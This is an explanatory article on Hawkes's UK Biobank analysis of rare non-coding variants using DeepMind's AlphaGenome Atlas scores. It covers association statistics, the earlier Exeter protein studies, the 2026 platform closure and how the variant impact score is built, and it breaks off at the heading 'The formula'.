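# The UK Biobank analysis published with Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas

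## What was analysed, and the genetics behind it

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of predictions about human DNA that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released on 8 September 2026. It covers all of the roughly 9 billion possible changes to a single DNA letter and estimates what each would do inside cells. Gareth Hawkes, a Medical Research Council fellow at the University of Exeter, led an analysis published with the release. He used the predictions to search the DNA of volunteers in UK Biobank, a British study that holds genetic and health data on about half a million people, for rare changes associated with unusually high or low levels of particular proteins in the blood. The search covered changes outside the parts of the genome that encode proteins. Geneticists test such changes in groups because each has too few carriers to test alone, and Hawkes kept only the changes in each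 group that the predictions ranked highest. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), he found 22% more associations this way. In a separate search, he found 19 regions of the genome linked to body mass index (BMI), a person's weight divided by the square of their height.

### Genes, proteins and non-coding DNA

DNA consists of two strands, each a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so each position is called a base pair. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). Researchers compare each person's DNA with a standard sequence, the reference genome. A place where someone's DNA differs from the reference is a variant, and a single-nucleotide variant changes a single letter. Three such changes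 are possible at each position, one for each letter other than the reference letter, so the Atlas has 9 billion entries.

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA, then cuts out some segments and joins the rest, which is called splicing. To build the protein, it reads the spliced RNA three letters at a time. Under the genetic code, each triplet, or codon, corresponds to one amino acid (the building blocks of proteins) or to a stop, so geneticists can work out how a changed letter in a protein-coding stretch of DNA, called a coding variant, affects the protein's sequence. One amino acid may replace another, the protein may end too early, or nothing may change. It is harder to tell whether an altered protein still works, but knowing the change gives geneticists a starting point. Tay-Sachs disease and sickle cell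 anaemia, the examples in Scientific American, can each result from a single coding variant.

Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Much of the other 98% has no known function, but it contains scattered sequences that control when, where and how strongly each gene is active. A variant in one of these sequences leaves the gene's protein-coding sequence unchanged but can still have large effects, in at least three ways.

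A variant can have an effect by changing splicing, in which the cell cuts RNA at sites marked by short sequences. A changed letter can destroy such a site or create a false one. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, describes a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe brain disorder with seizures, who had a variant in the gene DNM1. AlphaGenome, the model behind the Atlas, predicted that the variant creates a false splice site that lengthens the protein by 13 amino acids. The variant affects a version of the gene found only in the brain. Blood cells hardly use the affected segment, so earlier tests of RNA from blood had been inconclusive. Laboratory experiments later confirmed the prediction.

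A variant can also alter a gene's expression, which is how much product a cell makes from it. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA sequences, or motifs, and raise or lower gene expression. These motifs lie in the promoter, at the start of the gene, or in enhancers, which can be very far from the gene they control. In one form of leukaemia, mutations before, within and after the gene TAL1 all raise its expression, some by creating an enhancer where there was none. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the paper that introduced the model, used these mutations as a test case. For one mutation, AlphaGenome predicted both the chemical marks of a new enhancer and the rise in TAL1 RNA.

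The remaining route is DNA accessibility. In the cell nucleus, DNA is wound around proteins, and most transcription factors can reach their motifs only where the packing is loose. A variant that loosens or tightens the packing changes which factors can reach the DNA. Accessibility and expression do not always change together, though. Kahn reports that Julia Zeitlinger of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research, another early user of the Atlas, identified repressors that leave the DNA open but still keep the gene switched off.

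### What an association study tests

Apart from the sex chromosomes, everyone has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. The minor allele frequency (MAF) of a variant is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry its less common version. "Rare" here means a MAF below 0.1%. The protein analysis covered up to 54,189 people, who have about 108,000 copies of each chromosome in total, so a variant at the cut-off would appear about 108 times. Most of the many rare variants appear far less often. A separate 2026 study, *Genome-wide mapping of common and rare variant effects on adiposity across childhood*, included about 1.04 billion single-letter variants in the genomes of up to 490,640 UK Biobank participants.

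An association study asks whether people who carry a variant differ, on average, from people who do not. For a measured trait such as the level of a protein, the usual model is a regression:

trait = a + b × (copies of the variant) + covariates + error

The number of copies is 0, 1 or 2, and b is the average change in the trait per copy. Geneticists often express b in standard deviations (SD); about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. The covariates adjust for differences with other causes. In the adiposity study, they included age, sex and 20 numerical summaries of ancestry. Ancestry is included because a variant and a trait can both be more common in one population even if they are unrelated.

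The test then yields a P value, which is the probability of an association at least this strong if the variant had no relation to the trait. It is not the probability that the finding is wrong. At the customary threshold of 0.05, one in 20 tests of a variant with no effect will look like a discovery. That error rate is tolerable for a single test but too high for millions. Testing one inert variant against all 2,028 proteins in the protein analysis, for example, should produce about 100 false hits. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 2,028 tests and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a million, the convention in genome-wide studies of common variants. A study that tests many regions against many proteins needs an even stricter threshold. Testing 20,000 regions against 2,028 proteins would take some 40 million tests, giving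 a threshold near 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. Switzerland Omics (2026), a specialist's commentary on the Atlas manuscript, reports that one stretch of DNA in the protein analysis had a P value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, about one in 90 million, and still missed the study-wide threshold.

Strong associations easily remain significant after such corrections. *Genetic insights into lipoprotein(a) lowering and reproductive and offspring health outcomes*, another UK Biobank study, pooled rare variants around LPA, the gene for a component of the blood particle lipoprotein(a). Their association with blood levels of the particle had a P value of 1.14 × 10⁻²⁰¹. The study also tested these variants for adverse reproductive effects, but no association remained significant after correction for 520 tests.

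Even a secure association doesn't show which variant is responsible. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a harmless one can also show the association. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of studies that link variants to molecular measurements, along with a lack of statistical power to deal with rare variants.

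### Why rare non-coding variants are hard to study

Statistical power is low when few people carry a variant. For a trait measured in SD, the uncertainty of an estimated effect (its standard error) is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of carriers. To pass the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, an estimate must be about 5.5 standard errors from zero. A variant with 108 carriers therefore needs an effect of about half an SD, which is already large for a single letter of DNA. With ten carriers it needs 1.7 SD. With one carrier it needs about 5.5 SD, and even then nobody could tell whether the variant or something else about that person was responsible.

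Geneticists get round this by pooling variants. They count anyone with at least one variant from a chosen group as a carrier, and test the group as a whole. They group coding variants by gene, and use the genetic code to help decide which ones to include. The adiposity study, for example, tested each gene for an association with BMI, pooling rare variants that cut a protein short and, separately, rare amino-acid changes that a scoring method rated as damaging.

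Pooling variants works badly when most of them have no effect. Suppose ten people carry variants that lower a protein by 1 SD, and another hundred carry nearby variants that have no effect. The average across all 110 carriers is a drop of 0.09 SD, which is about one standard error from zero and could easily be chance. The ten people alone average a drop of 1 SD, more than three standard errors from zero. Groups of non-coding variants tend to have this problem because most letters in a regulatory region can change without consequence.

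There is also no equivalent of the genetic code for identifying those letters. The same kind of change may weaken the binding of a transcription factor at one position and do nothing a few letters along, and its effect may appear only in certain cell types. For years researchers mostly left the problem alone. In 2016 *Genome-wide compendium and functional assessment of in vivo heart enhancers* attributed the continuing focus on coding DNA to a lack of annotations and analytical tools for rare non-coding mutations. The study catalogued more than 80,000 likely heart enhancers, partly so that others could group rare variants by enhancer as they already did by gene. Such a catalogue shows where a regulatory region begins and ends, but not which of the hundreds of variants inside it matter. Predictions for every letter might fill this gap. Hawkes described the aim as reducing the number of variants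 to search through.

### The two UK Biobank analyses

The blood protein and BMI analyses described in the announcement differ in more than the trait studied. In the protein analysis, Hawkes tested whether rare variants were associated with levels of 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 people, according to figures Switzerland Omics takes from the manuscript. He ran the analysis with and without the Atlas predictions, so the 22% comes from comparing two ways of choosing variants in the same data.

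For BMI, he started with "hundreds of millions" of non-coding variants in UK Biobank and focused on the 1% that the Atlas ranks as most impactful. Google DeepMind didn't give the number of participants in this search, but it could be far higher than 54,000, because UK Biobank measured proteins in only part of the cohort but has BMI and whole genomes for nearly everyone. The announcement also doesn't include the number of regions the same search would have found without the filter, so it's impossible to tell from the published figures how much the Atlas contributed to finding the 19 regions.

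Shorter accounts omit these differences. The summary by Kohli and Avsec mentions the 54,000 participants, the 22% and the 19 BMI regions in consecutive sentences, as if they belonged to one study. Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo*, does much the same, and adds that an American institute then checked the result in the laboratory. Researchers at that institute, the Broad Institute, had instead checked the DNM1 variant from the patient with epilepsy, whose case had no connection with UK Biobank.

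Neither analysis tested whether variants are linked to a disease. The University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* has a headline about genetic regions that "could link to disease", which is a reasonable hope, since protein levels and BMI are both relevant to health. *Rare LRRFIP1 variants contribute to the pathophysiology of severe early-onset scoliosis*, which did test a disease, compared 3,668 UK Biobank participants who had a record of scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine, with 481,235 who had none. Hawkes made no such comparison, and his results do not show that any of the variants causes illness.

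### Authors and publication

The analysis is part of a longer manuscript on the whole database, also titled *AlphaGenome Atlas*, whose first authors are Jun Cheng, Kyle Taylor and Lauren Nicolaisen. Hawkes is also an author, as are the Exeter geneticists Robin Beaumont, Kartik Chundru, Michael Weedon and Caroline Wright. Kahn calls Hawkes and the other outside scientists early testers, whom DeepMind gave access before the release, but they were also co-authors. They include Zeitlinger, as well as Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria, who led the DNM1 work at the Broad Institute. This is common for a new scientific resource, but it means the UK Biobank results come from a team involved in the Atlas, and a group that had no part in building or launching it could still get a different figure.

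The manuscript is a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. Kahn wrote on the day of the release that it was going to bioRxiv, a biology server. It apparently went to the medical server medRxiv instead. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, a paper from October 2026, lists it there with an identifier dated 16 September. No journal version had appeared by early December 2026.

On 11 November, DeepMind announced a new model with better predictions for individual cell types (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaGenome 2*). The scores published with it cover about 7 million variants, mostly common ones, so the Atlas, which was built on the original AlphaGenome, remains the larger resource for the rare variants that Hawkes studied.

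## The UK Biobank data and the earlier search for rare non-coding effects

Hawkes and his colleagues at Exeter had searched UK Biobank for rare non-coding variants before the Atlas existed. They first reported results for blood proteins in a preprint, *Whole genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect non-coding variants and regions* (Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues, 2023), and then published a larger version in Nature Genetics, *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues, 2025). They found hundreds of associations but had only crude ways of choosing which variants to group together. The Atlas analysis used the same volunteers and protein measurements, but had a new way of choosing which variants to group.

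### Half a million genomes

The volunteers, most of them healthy, gave samples and information about themselves between 2006 and 2010, according to Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024). UK Biobank first examined their DNA with genotyping chips, which check a fixed list of positions, and estimated other variants from patterns in reference genomes, giving about 96 million variants. This method works well for common variants but poorly for rare ones, which are often missing from both the chip and the reference genomes. UK Biobank then used exome sequencing, which read the 2–3% of the genome that contains the protein-coding stretches and left out nearly everything else.

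Only whole-genome sequencing covers rare variants in the remaining DNA. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium, 2025) described the finished dataset. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and here the fragments covered each position an average of 32.5 times. Repeated reads help because the machines misread some letters, and because a variant that someone carries in only one copy appears in about half of the fragments covering its position.

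The gain was greatest between genes, where exome sequencing had found 182,763 variants and whole-genome sequencing found 601 million. Exome sequencing had also missed 69% of variants in the 5′ untranslated region (UTR) and 90% of those in the 3′ UTR, the stretches at the start and end of a gene's RNA that the cell does not translate into protein.

These genomes contain about a billion single-letter variants, roughly a ninth of the number in the Atlas. When the consortium counted variants in random subsets of the participants, the number of very rare variants kept rising with sample size, up to the full cohort. Sequencing more people would therefore reveal variants that nobody in the cohort carries, and the Atlas already has predictions for all the single-letter ones.

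Sequencing quality varies along the genome. The consortium checked it by comparing 177 pairs of identical twins, whose DNA should match. The twins' results differed 0.04% of the time in regions that are easy to sequence and 1.65% of the time in difficult ones. Particular genes can therefore have serious problems even when the average error rate is low, as the Exeter team later discovered.

The consortium also sorted participants by genetic ancestry, using a classifier trained on gnomAD, a public collection of human genomes. It placed 458,855 people, or 93.5%, in the non-Finnish European group, 9,674 in the South Asian, 9,229 in the African, 2,869 in the Ashkenazi Jewish and 2,245 in the East Asian. It could not confidently place the other 7,768 in any of these groups. The imbalance affects which variants a study can find. In a combined analysis of all five groups, 126 associations were strongest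 in one of the four smaller groups. Almost all of the variants in these associations had a frequency below 0.5% among the Europeans.

### Measuring thousands of proteins at once

The protein data come from the UK Biobank Pharma Proteomics Project, a collaboration with drug companies. It measured 2,932 proteins in blood from up to 54,219 participants, of whom 54,189 passed quality checks. The Atlas analysis also included up to 54,189 people. The project drew most of these people at random from the cohort, and its member companies chose several thousand of the others.

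The project used a method from the company Olink that relies on antibodies, molecules that each attach to a particular protein. Two antibodies attach to each protein at different spots, and each carries a short strand of DNA. When both are attached to the same protein molecule, their strands are close enough to pair up. An enzyme then extends the paired strands into a single piece of DNA whose sequence identifies the protein. The laboratory copies these pieces and counts them with a sequencing machine. Because a signal requires both antibodies, one that attaches to the wrong protein usually produces no signal, so the laboratory can measure many proteins in one small sample.

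The counts show whether one person has more of a protein than another, but not its concentration. For each protein, Hawkes and his colleagues ranked the participants and replaced the ranks with values from a bell curve, so that a few extreme readings could not dominate the result. They therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD). In the preprint, they reported that variants predicted to disable a gene lowered its protein by an average of 0.94 SD, or roughly half the raw level.

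An antibody assay can also register less protein when the amount has not changed, if a coding variant alters the spot where the antibody attaches. Most non-coding variants do not change the protein's sequence, so they cannot cause this error themselves, but people might inherit one together with a coding variant that does. Hawkes and colleagues looked for such pairs and found that none of their rare non-coding variants had even a weak correlation with a coding variant.

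Hawkes and his colleagues also drew on an earlier comparison of Olink with SomaScan, a rival method that uses folded strands of DNA instead of antibodies. Measurements from the two methods agreed closely for 551 proteins, including 261 that the team kept for its main results. Those 261 made up 25% of the proteins kept but accounted for 37.5% of the associations with groups of non-coding variants. If faulty antibody binding had produced most of the associations, the 261 proteins would more likely have accounted for less than 25% of them.

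### Why proteins are a good first test

If a regulatory variant weakens a promoter, the cell makes less RNA from the gene and then usually less protein. The variant affects a trait such as BMI much less directly, because the change in protein must first alter how some tissue works, and many other genes, diet and exercise also influence BMI. A single variant can therefore change the level of a protein substantially without having a detectable effect on BMI.

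For a protein, researchers also have an obvious place to start looking, which is the gene that encodes it. Hawkes, Beaumont and colleagues had no such starting point when they studied height in *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals* (2024). Geneticists call a variant associated with a protein's level a protein quantitative trait locus, or pQTL. It is a *cis*-pQTL if it lies near the encoding gene and a *trans*-pQTL if it lies elsewhere. In the protein studies, Hawkes and his colleagues searched the encoding gene and one million base pairs on either side, since associations from further away are more likely to be *trans*.

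Each search covered less than 0.1% of the genome. This reduced the number of tests, and therefore the number of chance findings. It also gave each result some plausibility from the start, because a variant near a gene could well be acting on that gene.

Because of this restriction, the search can miss nearly all of the proteins a variant affects. In the preprint, Hawkes and colleagues found a deletion of 12 DNA letters within the gene ASGR1 by its association with two proteins encoded nearby. When they then tested it against all the other proteins, it was associated with 279 more, encoded elsewhere in the genome.

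Blood measurements also only partly reflect what happens in the rest of the body. Some proteins normally enter the blood, while others mostly stay inside the cells of one tissue. In the published study, associations in enhancers were more concentrated among secreted proteins. The associations from one type of search were most concentrated in DNA that is active in blood vessels, followed by the liver. A variant that acts only in the brain, like the DNM1 variant in the epilepsy case, might have no detectable effect in blood.

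### From the preprint to the published study

Before UK Biobank released its protein data, whole-genome studies of proteins were small. Gilly and colleagues (2020), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of the cardiometabolic proteome*, studied 257 proteins in 1,328 people and found rare *cis*-pQTLs for five genes. Three large studies of the UK Biobank proteins followed in 2023, but two used imputed variants and the third used exome sequencing, so none covered the full range of rare non-coding variants.

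The Exeter preprint, which appeared that November, covered 1,450 proteins in 20,038 people of European ancestry. It reported 777 associations between single rare non-coding variants and proteins, and 108 regions in which a group of rare variants was associated with a protein. For the 2025 paper, Hawkes and colleagues had about 50,000 participants, 46,362 of them in the main European-ancestry analysis. They examined 1.1 billion variants and 2,907 proteins, and ran 123 million tests on groups of non-coding variants. The number of regions more than tripled to 357, but the number of single-variant associations fell to 604, even though the sample had more than doubled.

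The fall is most likely due to a problem the team found during the work. Their first analysis produced 13,457 *cis*-pQTLs of all frequencies, and some proteins had implausibly many. CD177 had 49 that appeared statistically independent. Part of the gene for CD177 had almost no usable sequence data, so a variant there that changed the protein would be missing from the dataset. Several neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit with it could then each appear to have part of its effect, making one real signal look like many. Genes whose number of copies varies from person to person caused a similar problem. Two genes for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, had 25 and 27 signals.

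Hawkes and his colleagues responded by dropping 1,247 proteins with poor sequence coverage around their genes. They dropped another 618 because the estimated effects changed too much when they analysed neighbouring variants together, a sign that the responsible variant might be missing. The paper's main results apply only to the remaining 1,026 proteins, about a third of those measured. The Atlas analysis included 2,028 proteins, so it must have selected them differently, and its 22% increase is not measured against the 357 regions.

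### What single variants showed

Hawkes and his colleagues counted a variant as rare if its frequency was below 1% when they tested it singly, or below 0.1% when they tested it in a group. The 604 single-variant associations involved 369 proteins. In 57% of these associations, the variant lay inside the gene for the protein or within 5,000 base pairs of its UTRs. In others, it was up to 993,000 base pairs away.

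Compared with all the variants tested close to the gene, the associated ones there had 24 times the odds of lying in the 5′ UTR and 209 times the odds of lying at a predicted splice site within an intron, a segment the cell cuts out of the RNA. Biologists can predict the effect of a change most easily in these places. The more distant variants, in DNA assigned to other genes, showed no such pattern.

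The average absolute effect of the significant non-coding variants was 1.15 SD, which is 57% of the average for variants that disable a gene and 74% of the average for those that swap one amino acid for another. All three averages include only variants that passed the significance threshold, which favours large effects. At the study's threshold of 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰, an estimate must be about 6.3 standard errors from zero. A variant with only five carriers, the fewest the team allowed, would need an effect of about 2.8 SD to pass. Typical rare non-coding variants probably have much smaller effects.

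Hawkes and his colleagues also found that 86% of the rare coding variants lowered the protein, as expected, since changes to a protein-coding sequence that have an effect usually do damage. Among non-coding variants, 65% lowered the protein and about a third raised it, so the abstract overstates the balance when it describes non-coding variation as "almost as likely to increase or decrease protein levels". Non-coding variants can raise protein levels because a changed letter can strengthen an enhancer as well as weaken one, or stop a repressor from attaching.

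The team repeated the single-variant tests in people of South Asian and African ancestry, about a thousand in each group. Effects correlated fairly well with those in Europeans, at 0.80 for the South Asian group and 0.66 for the African group, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. There was no comparable outside dataset in which to replicate the findings.

### What groups of variants showed

The 2025 paper used aggregate tests, which test a group of variants together, on 182 million variants with a frequency below 0.1%, including many that only one person carried. Because the groups overlapped heavily, a Bonferroni correction would have been too strict. The team ran the same analysis on 20 random traits with no genetic basis and used the smallest P value, 8.71 × 10⁻⁹, as the threshold.

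An aggregate test can pass this threshold for the wrong reason, for example because several carriers also have a coding variant in the same gene. The team therefore adjusted for common pQTLs and for every coding variant in the gene that encodes the protein. They then added the variants from the strongest remaining group for each protein to the model and tested the other groups again, repeating this until no further group passed. This left 357 conditionally independent associations, meaning that each reflects an effect the others do not explain.

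Most of the 357 groups contained at least one variant that was significant by itself. The other 74, or 21%, did not, and single-variant tests would have missed them altogether. (The paper's discussion mentions 464 further regions that single-variant testing missed, which cannot be right if there were only 357 in total.)

Hawkes and his colleagues used several aggregate tests, which make different assumptions about the variants in a group. The burden test works best when most of the variants affect the trait in the same direction. It gave the strongest result for 39% of the associations with groups of coding variants, but for only 10 of the 357 non-coding associations. Tests that allow for mixed directions and many inactive variants did better for the rest. The team concluded that their non-coding groups mixed variants with opposite effects and active variants with inactive ones, and that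 better annotation would make more associations detectable, a prediction the Atlas analysis tests directly.

### How the study sorted non-coding variants

To build the groups, the team combined location with several measures of whether a stretch of DNA seems important.

| Basis for grouping | Variants included |
|---|---|
| Position relative to a gene | Those in its UTRs or introns, or within 5,000 base pairs of its UTRs, divided into smaller categories |
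| Regulatory annotation | Those in promoters, enhancers and other elements listed in the Ensembl database, or in DNA that produces non-coding RNA |
| Sliding window | All non-coding variants in a stretch of 2,000 base pairs, with each stretch overlapping the next by half |
| Conservation | Those at positions or in stretches that have changed little across species |
| Constraint | Those in stretches where people have fewer variants than expected |
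| JARVIS | Those scoring above 0.99 |
| SpliceAI | Those with a high predicted effect on splicing |

The sliding windows guarded against gaps in the annotations. One window, inside an intron of the gene LAMP3, was strongly associated with the LAMP3 protein, although Ensembl listed no regulatory element there. In all, 34 proteins had an association from a sliding window, and for these proteins the windows raised the number of non-coding associations from 81 to 109.

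Conservation and constraint are both signs of past natural selection. A letter of DNA is conserved if it has stayed the same across many species, probably because changes to it were harmful and died out. The team measured conservation with a score called GERP. Constraint is a similar idea applied within our own species. Mutations arise all over the genome, so a stretch with unusually few variants among living people has probably lost some to natural selection.

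JARVIS, published in 2021, is a machine-learning score for non-coding DNA that combines measures of constraint with the surrounding sequence. According to Switzerland Omics, the Atlas analysis used it as an older filter for comparison.

These scores added little to the 2025 results. More than 90% of the 357 associations appeared without any filter for conservation or constraint. Another 18 appeared only when the team restricted the analysis to highly conserved variants, and 16 only with variants whose JARVIS score was above 0.99. In the preprint, Hawkes and colleagues compared the variants more directly, checking whether non-coding pQTLs scored higher than the others they had tested. The pQTLs scored higher on JARVIS and on CADD, a general measure of how damaging a variant is likely to be, but not on conservation. Filtering by CADD produced no non-coding group associations. The team noted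 that most such scores, especially those based on conservation, are trained mainly on coding DNA, and called better methods for the non-coding genome "urgently needed".

Part of the difficulty was that grouping variants by location alone puts too many of them together. In the preprint, the area around each gene contained about one variant for every ten base pairs, so a window of 2,000 base pairs would hold around 200. Conservation can narrow the group to certain positions, but it gives the same score to all three possible changes at a position, even if one destroys a binding site and another has no effect. Constraint is coarser still, since the team measured it over 1,000 base pairs at a time. Neither indicates whether a change would raise or lower a gene's expression, or in which cells. Ensembl has annotations for individual tissues, but testing a separate set of groups for each tissue would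 have multiplied the number of tests and made the threshold harder to reach.

The exceptions were variants whose effects the team could predict. In the preprint, one group of variants in the 5′ UTR of the gene CAPG, each of which created an extra signal to start building a protein, together lowered CAPG by 1.23 SD. Another group, in the introns of LRPAP1, lowered the LRPAP1 protein by 1.39 SD. SpliceAI, a neural network trained on splicing, had rated these variants as likely to disrupt splicing. In both groups the variants shared a mechanism and a burden test worked well. But the approach covered only a few kinds of change, and the team had no equivalent for most variants in promoters and enhancers.

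### The platform and its closure in 2026

When UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded copies and signed an agreement to delete them afterwards. Whole genomes for half a million people are too large for downloading to be practical. UK Biobank announced a Research Analysis Platform, which the company DNAnexus runs on Amazon's servers, in *Innovative Cloud-Based Research Analysis Platform Launched to Increase Scale and Accessibility* (2021). Researchers log in, analyse the data there and download their results. From 2024, nearly all access to UK Biobank data, not just the genomes, had to go through the platform.

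UK Biobank prohibited downloads of individual participants' data, but it had no system for checking the files people downloaded. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned that someone was offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank traced three listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). The data did not include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them. At the British government's request, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers and said the platform would stay closed until there was a check on every download.

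UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* gave September as the planned start of a phased reopening and listed further conditions, including approval from the public bodies that supply health records. On 14 September, six days after the Atlas release, a researcher was still asking on UK Biobank's forum page *UKB-RAP* (2026) whether users could at least continue their analyses. The phased reopening was under way by December, according to the University of Manchester's notice for local users, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

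The closure covered the last four months before the Atlas release. Hawkes needed the platform to work with the genomes, so he almost certainly ran his analyses before it closed and could not repeat them when DeepMind updated its predictions. The published results therefore probably use slightly older versions of the Atlas than the one now available. Small revisions would make little difference to most variants, but some near the cut-off for the top 1% could move in or out of a group. If the group had only a few variants, moving one could noticeably change the result. Because of the closure, outside researchers also could not rerun the analysis with the public scores in the first weeks after the release.

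## How each DNA change gets an impact score

In their 2025 study, Hawkes and his colleagues had no general way to tell which changes in a promoter or enhancer mattered. The Atlas provides one, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which is a single number for each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes. DeepMind calculated the scores in two stages. AlphaGenome first predicted how each change would alter thousands of molecular measurements. A second, much smaller model then combined these predictions with information about proteins and evolution.

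### From DNA sequence to molecular predictions

AlphaGenome is a neural network that takes a stretch of DNA 1,048,576 letters long and predicts many sets of laboratory measurements along it. Biologists call each set a track. One track might show how much RNA liver cells make from each position, and another how accessible the DNA is in a type of blood cell. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* lists 5,930 human tracks. They cover gene expression, splicing, DNA accessibility, the attachment of transcription factors, chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, and contacts between distant stretches of folded DNA.

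A stretch this long usually includes both a gene and its distant enhancers. Of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer–gene pairs, 465 were less than a million letters apart. Some layers of the network detect short patterns, such as motifs, and others relate distant parts of the sequence to each other.

DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on measurements from human and mouse cells, paired with each species' reference genome. The model learned which sequences tend to go with which measurements by comparing different places in the genome, rather than people with and without a variant. It must apply what it learned to sequences that occur in neither reference genome. To prepare it for this, DeepMind added random mutations to the training sequences and trained a final "student" model to reproduce the predictions of a group of earlier models for those mutated sequences. Without the mutations, the student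 was worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression.

To score a variant, researchers run the model twice on the same sequence, once with the reference letter and once with the changed letter. One of the paper's examples is a change from A to C at position 36,201,698 of chromosome 22, near the gene APOL4. In GTEx, a collection of tissue samples from fewer than a thousand donors, the C is associated with lower expression of APOL4. AlphaGenome also predicted less RNA from the sequence with the C. The researchers then changed the surrounding letters one at a time in the model. The results suggested that the variant lowers expression by disrupting a splice site, which leaves the cell with a faulty RNA.

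The next step reduces each pair of predicted tracks to one number. For gene expression, AlphaGenome's software uses only the gene's exons, the segments that remain in the RNA after splicing. Google DeepMind's documentation page *alphagenome.models.variant_scorers.GeneMaskLFCScorer* defines the score as the logarithm of the ratio between the two predicted expression levels. The APOL4 variant scored −1.52, a predicted fall in expression of roughly two thirds or more.

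For accessibility, the software compares its predictions for the reference and altered sequences in a window around the variant. One option described in Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* is to add up the signal in the window for each sequence, add 1, take the logarithm to base 2, and subtract the reference result from the altered one. If the total signal fell from 99 to 49, the score would be log₂(50) − log₂(100), or −1.

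Splicing has its own score, which combines three predictions: where the splice sites are, how often the cell uses them, and which sites it joins together. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommends taking the largest change in each prediction, whether an increase or a decrease, and dividing the third by five before combining them. According to Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect*, the result has no upper limit, but most variants score between 0 and 6.

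These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. DeepMind compared the APOL4 score with the scores of common variants and found it more extreme than about 99% of them. But there is no agreed cut-off for a large effect. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint, notes that users choose their own cut-off and apply it across the whole genome. This is risky because AlphaGenome's errors vary across the genome. For example, the model underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers, so a single cut-off will tend to miss variants in them.

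### What the Atlas contains

The Atlas holds about 27,000 numbers for each variant on average, according to Switzerland Omics. That is far more than the number of tracks, partly because a variant gets a separate expression score for each nearby gene. About 12,000 of the numbers measure how active the DNA is, not how much the variant changes that activity.

AlphaGenome scores a variant in less than a second on a fast graphics processor. At one second each, 9 billion variants would take one processor about 285 years, so few laboratories could have done the work themselves. The database is one petabyte (a million gigabytes), which Google DeepMind says is more than 30 times the size of its protein structure database. It also includes predictions for over 100 million short insertions and deletions found in people, and a catalogue of more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs and their locations.

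A researcher analysing a cohort needs only a small part of this, the 88.5-gigabyte file of AVI scores. They can look up a variant by its chromosome, its position, and the original and changed DNA letters. The scores are free for non-commercial research, but the terms of use forbid training machine-learning models on them or using them for clinical decisions.

AlphaGenome predicts the effect of each change by placing it alone in the reference genome. People differ from the reference at millions of positions, and another variant nearby could strengthen or cancel the effect. DeepMind had not tested AlphaGenome on whole personal genomes when it published the model, and it acknowledged that similar models do poorly on them.

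### The 18 inputs to the score

To calculate the AVI score, DeepMind first reduced AlphaGenome's predictions for each variant to ten features, one for each type of measurement. It then added eight features from other sources.

| Input | Number of features | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq and ATAC-seq | 2 | DNA accessibility, measured in two ways |
| Transcription factor ChIP-seq | 1 | Where transcription factors attach |
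| Histone ChIP-seq | 1 | Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA |
| CAGE and PRO-cap | 2 | Where cells start copying DNA into RNA, and how often |
| RNA-seq | 1 | Gene expression |
| Splicing | 1 | How the cell cuts and joins the RNA |
| Polyadenylation | 1 | Where the finished RNA ends |
| Contact maps | 1 | Which stretches of folded DNA touch |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Predicted damage from replacing one amino acid with another |
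| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | Whether the change cuts the protein short or shifts its three-letter reading frame, removes its start signal, or removes its stop signal |
| Conservation | 2 | How little the DNA has changed, in alignments of 470 and 241 mammal genomes |
| Insertion and deletion flags | 2 | Whether the variant adds or removes letters |

AlphaMissense is an earlier DeepMind model for coding variants. It and the protein-disruption flags provide no useful information about non-coding variants, and the last two flags are zero for any single-letter change. For the variants that matter most in the UK Biobank analyses, the score therefore depends on 12 inputs, ten from AlphaGenome and two from conservation.

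Reducing thousands of predictions to ten features discards a lot of detail. A variant that affects a gene in the brain and one that affects a gene in the liver could have the same value for the RNA-seq feature. The direction of the effect is probably lost too, since a score for overall impact should be high whether expression rises or falls. Two variants with the same AVI score may therefore change a protein's level in opposite directions.

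### The formula

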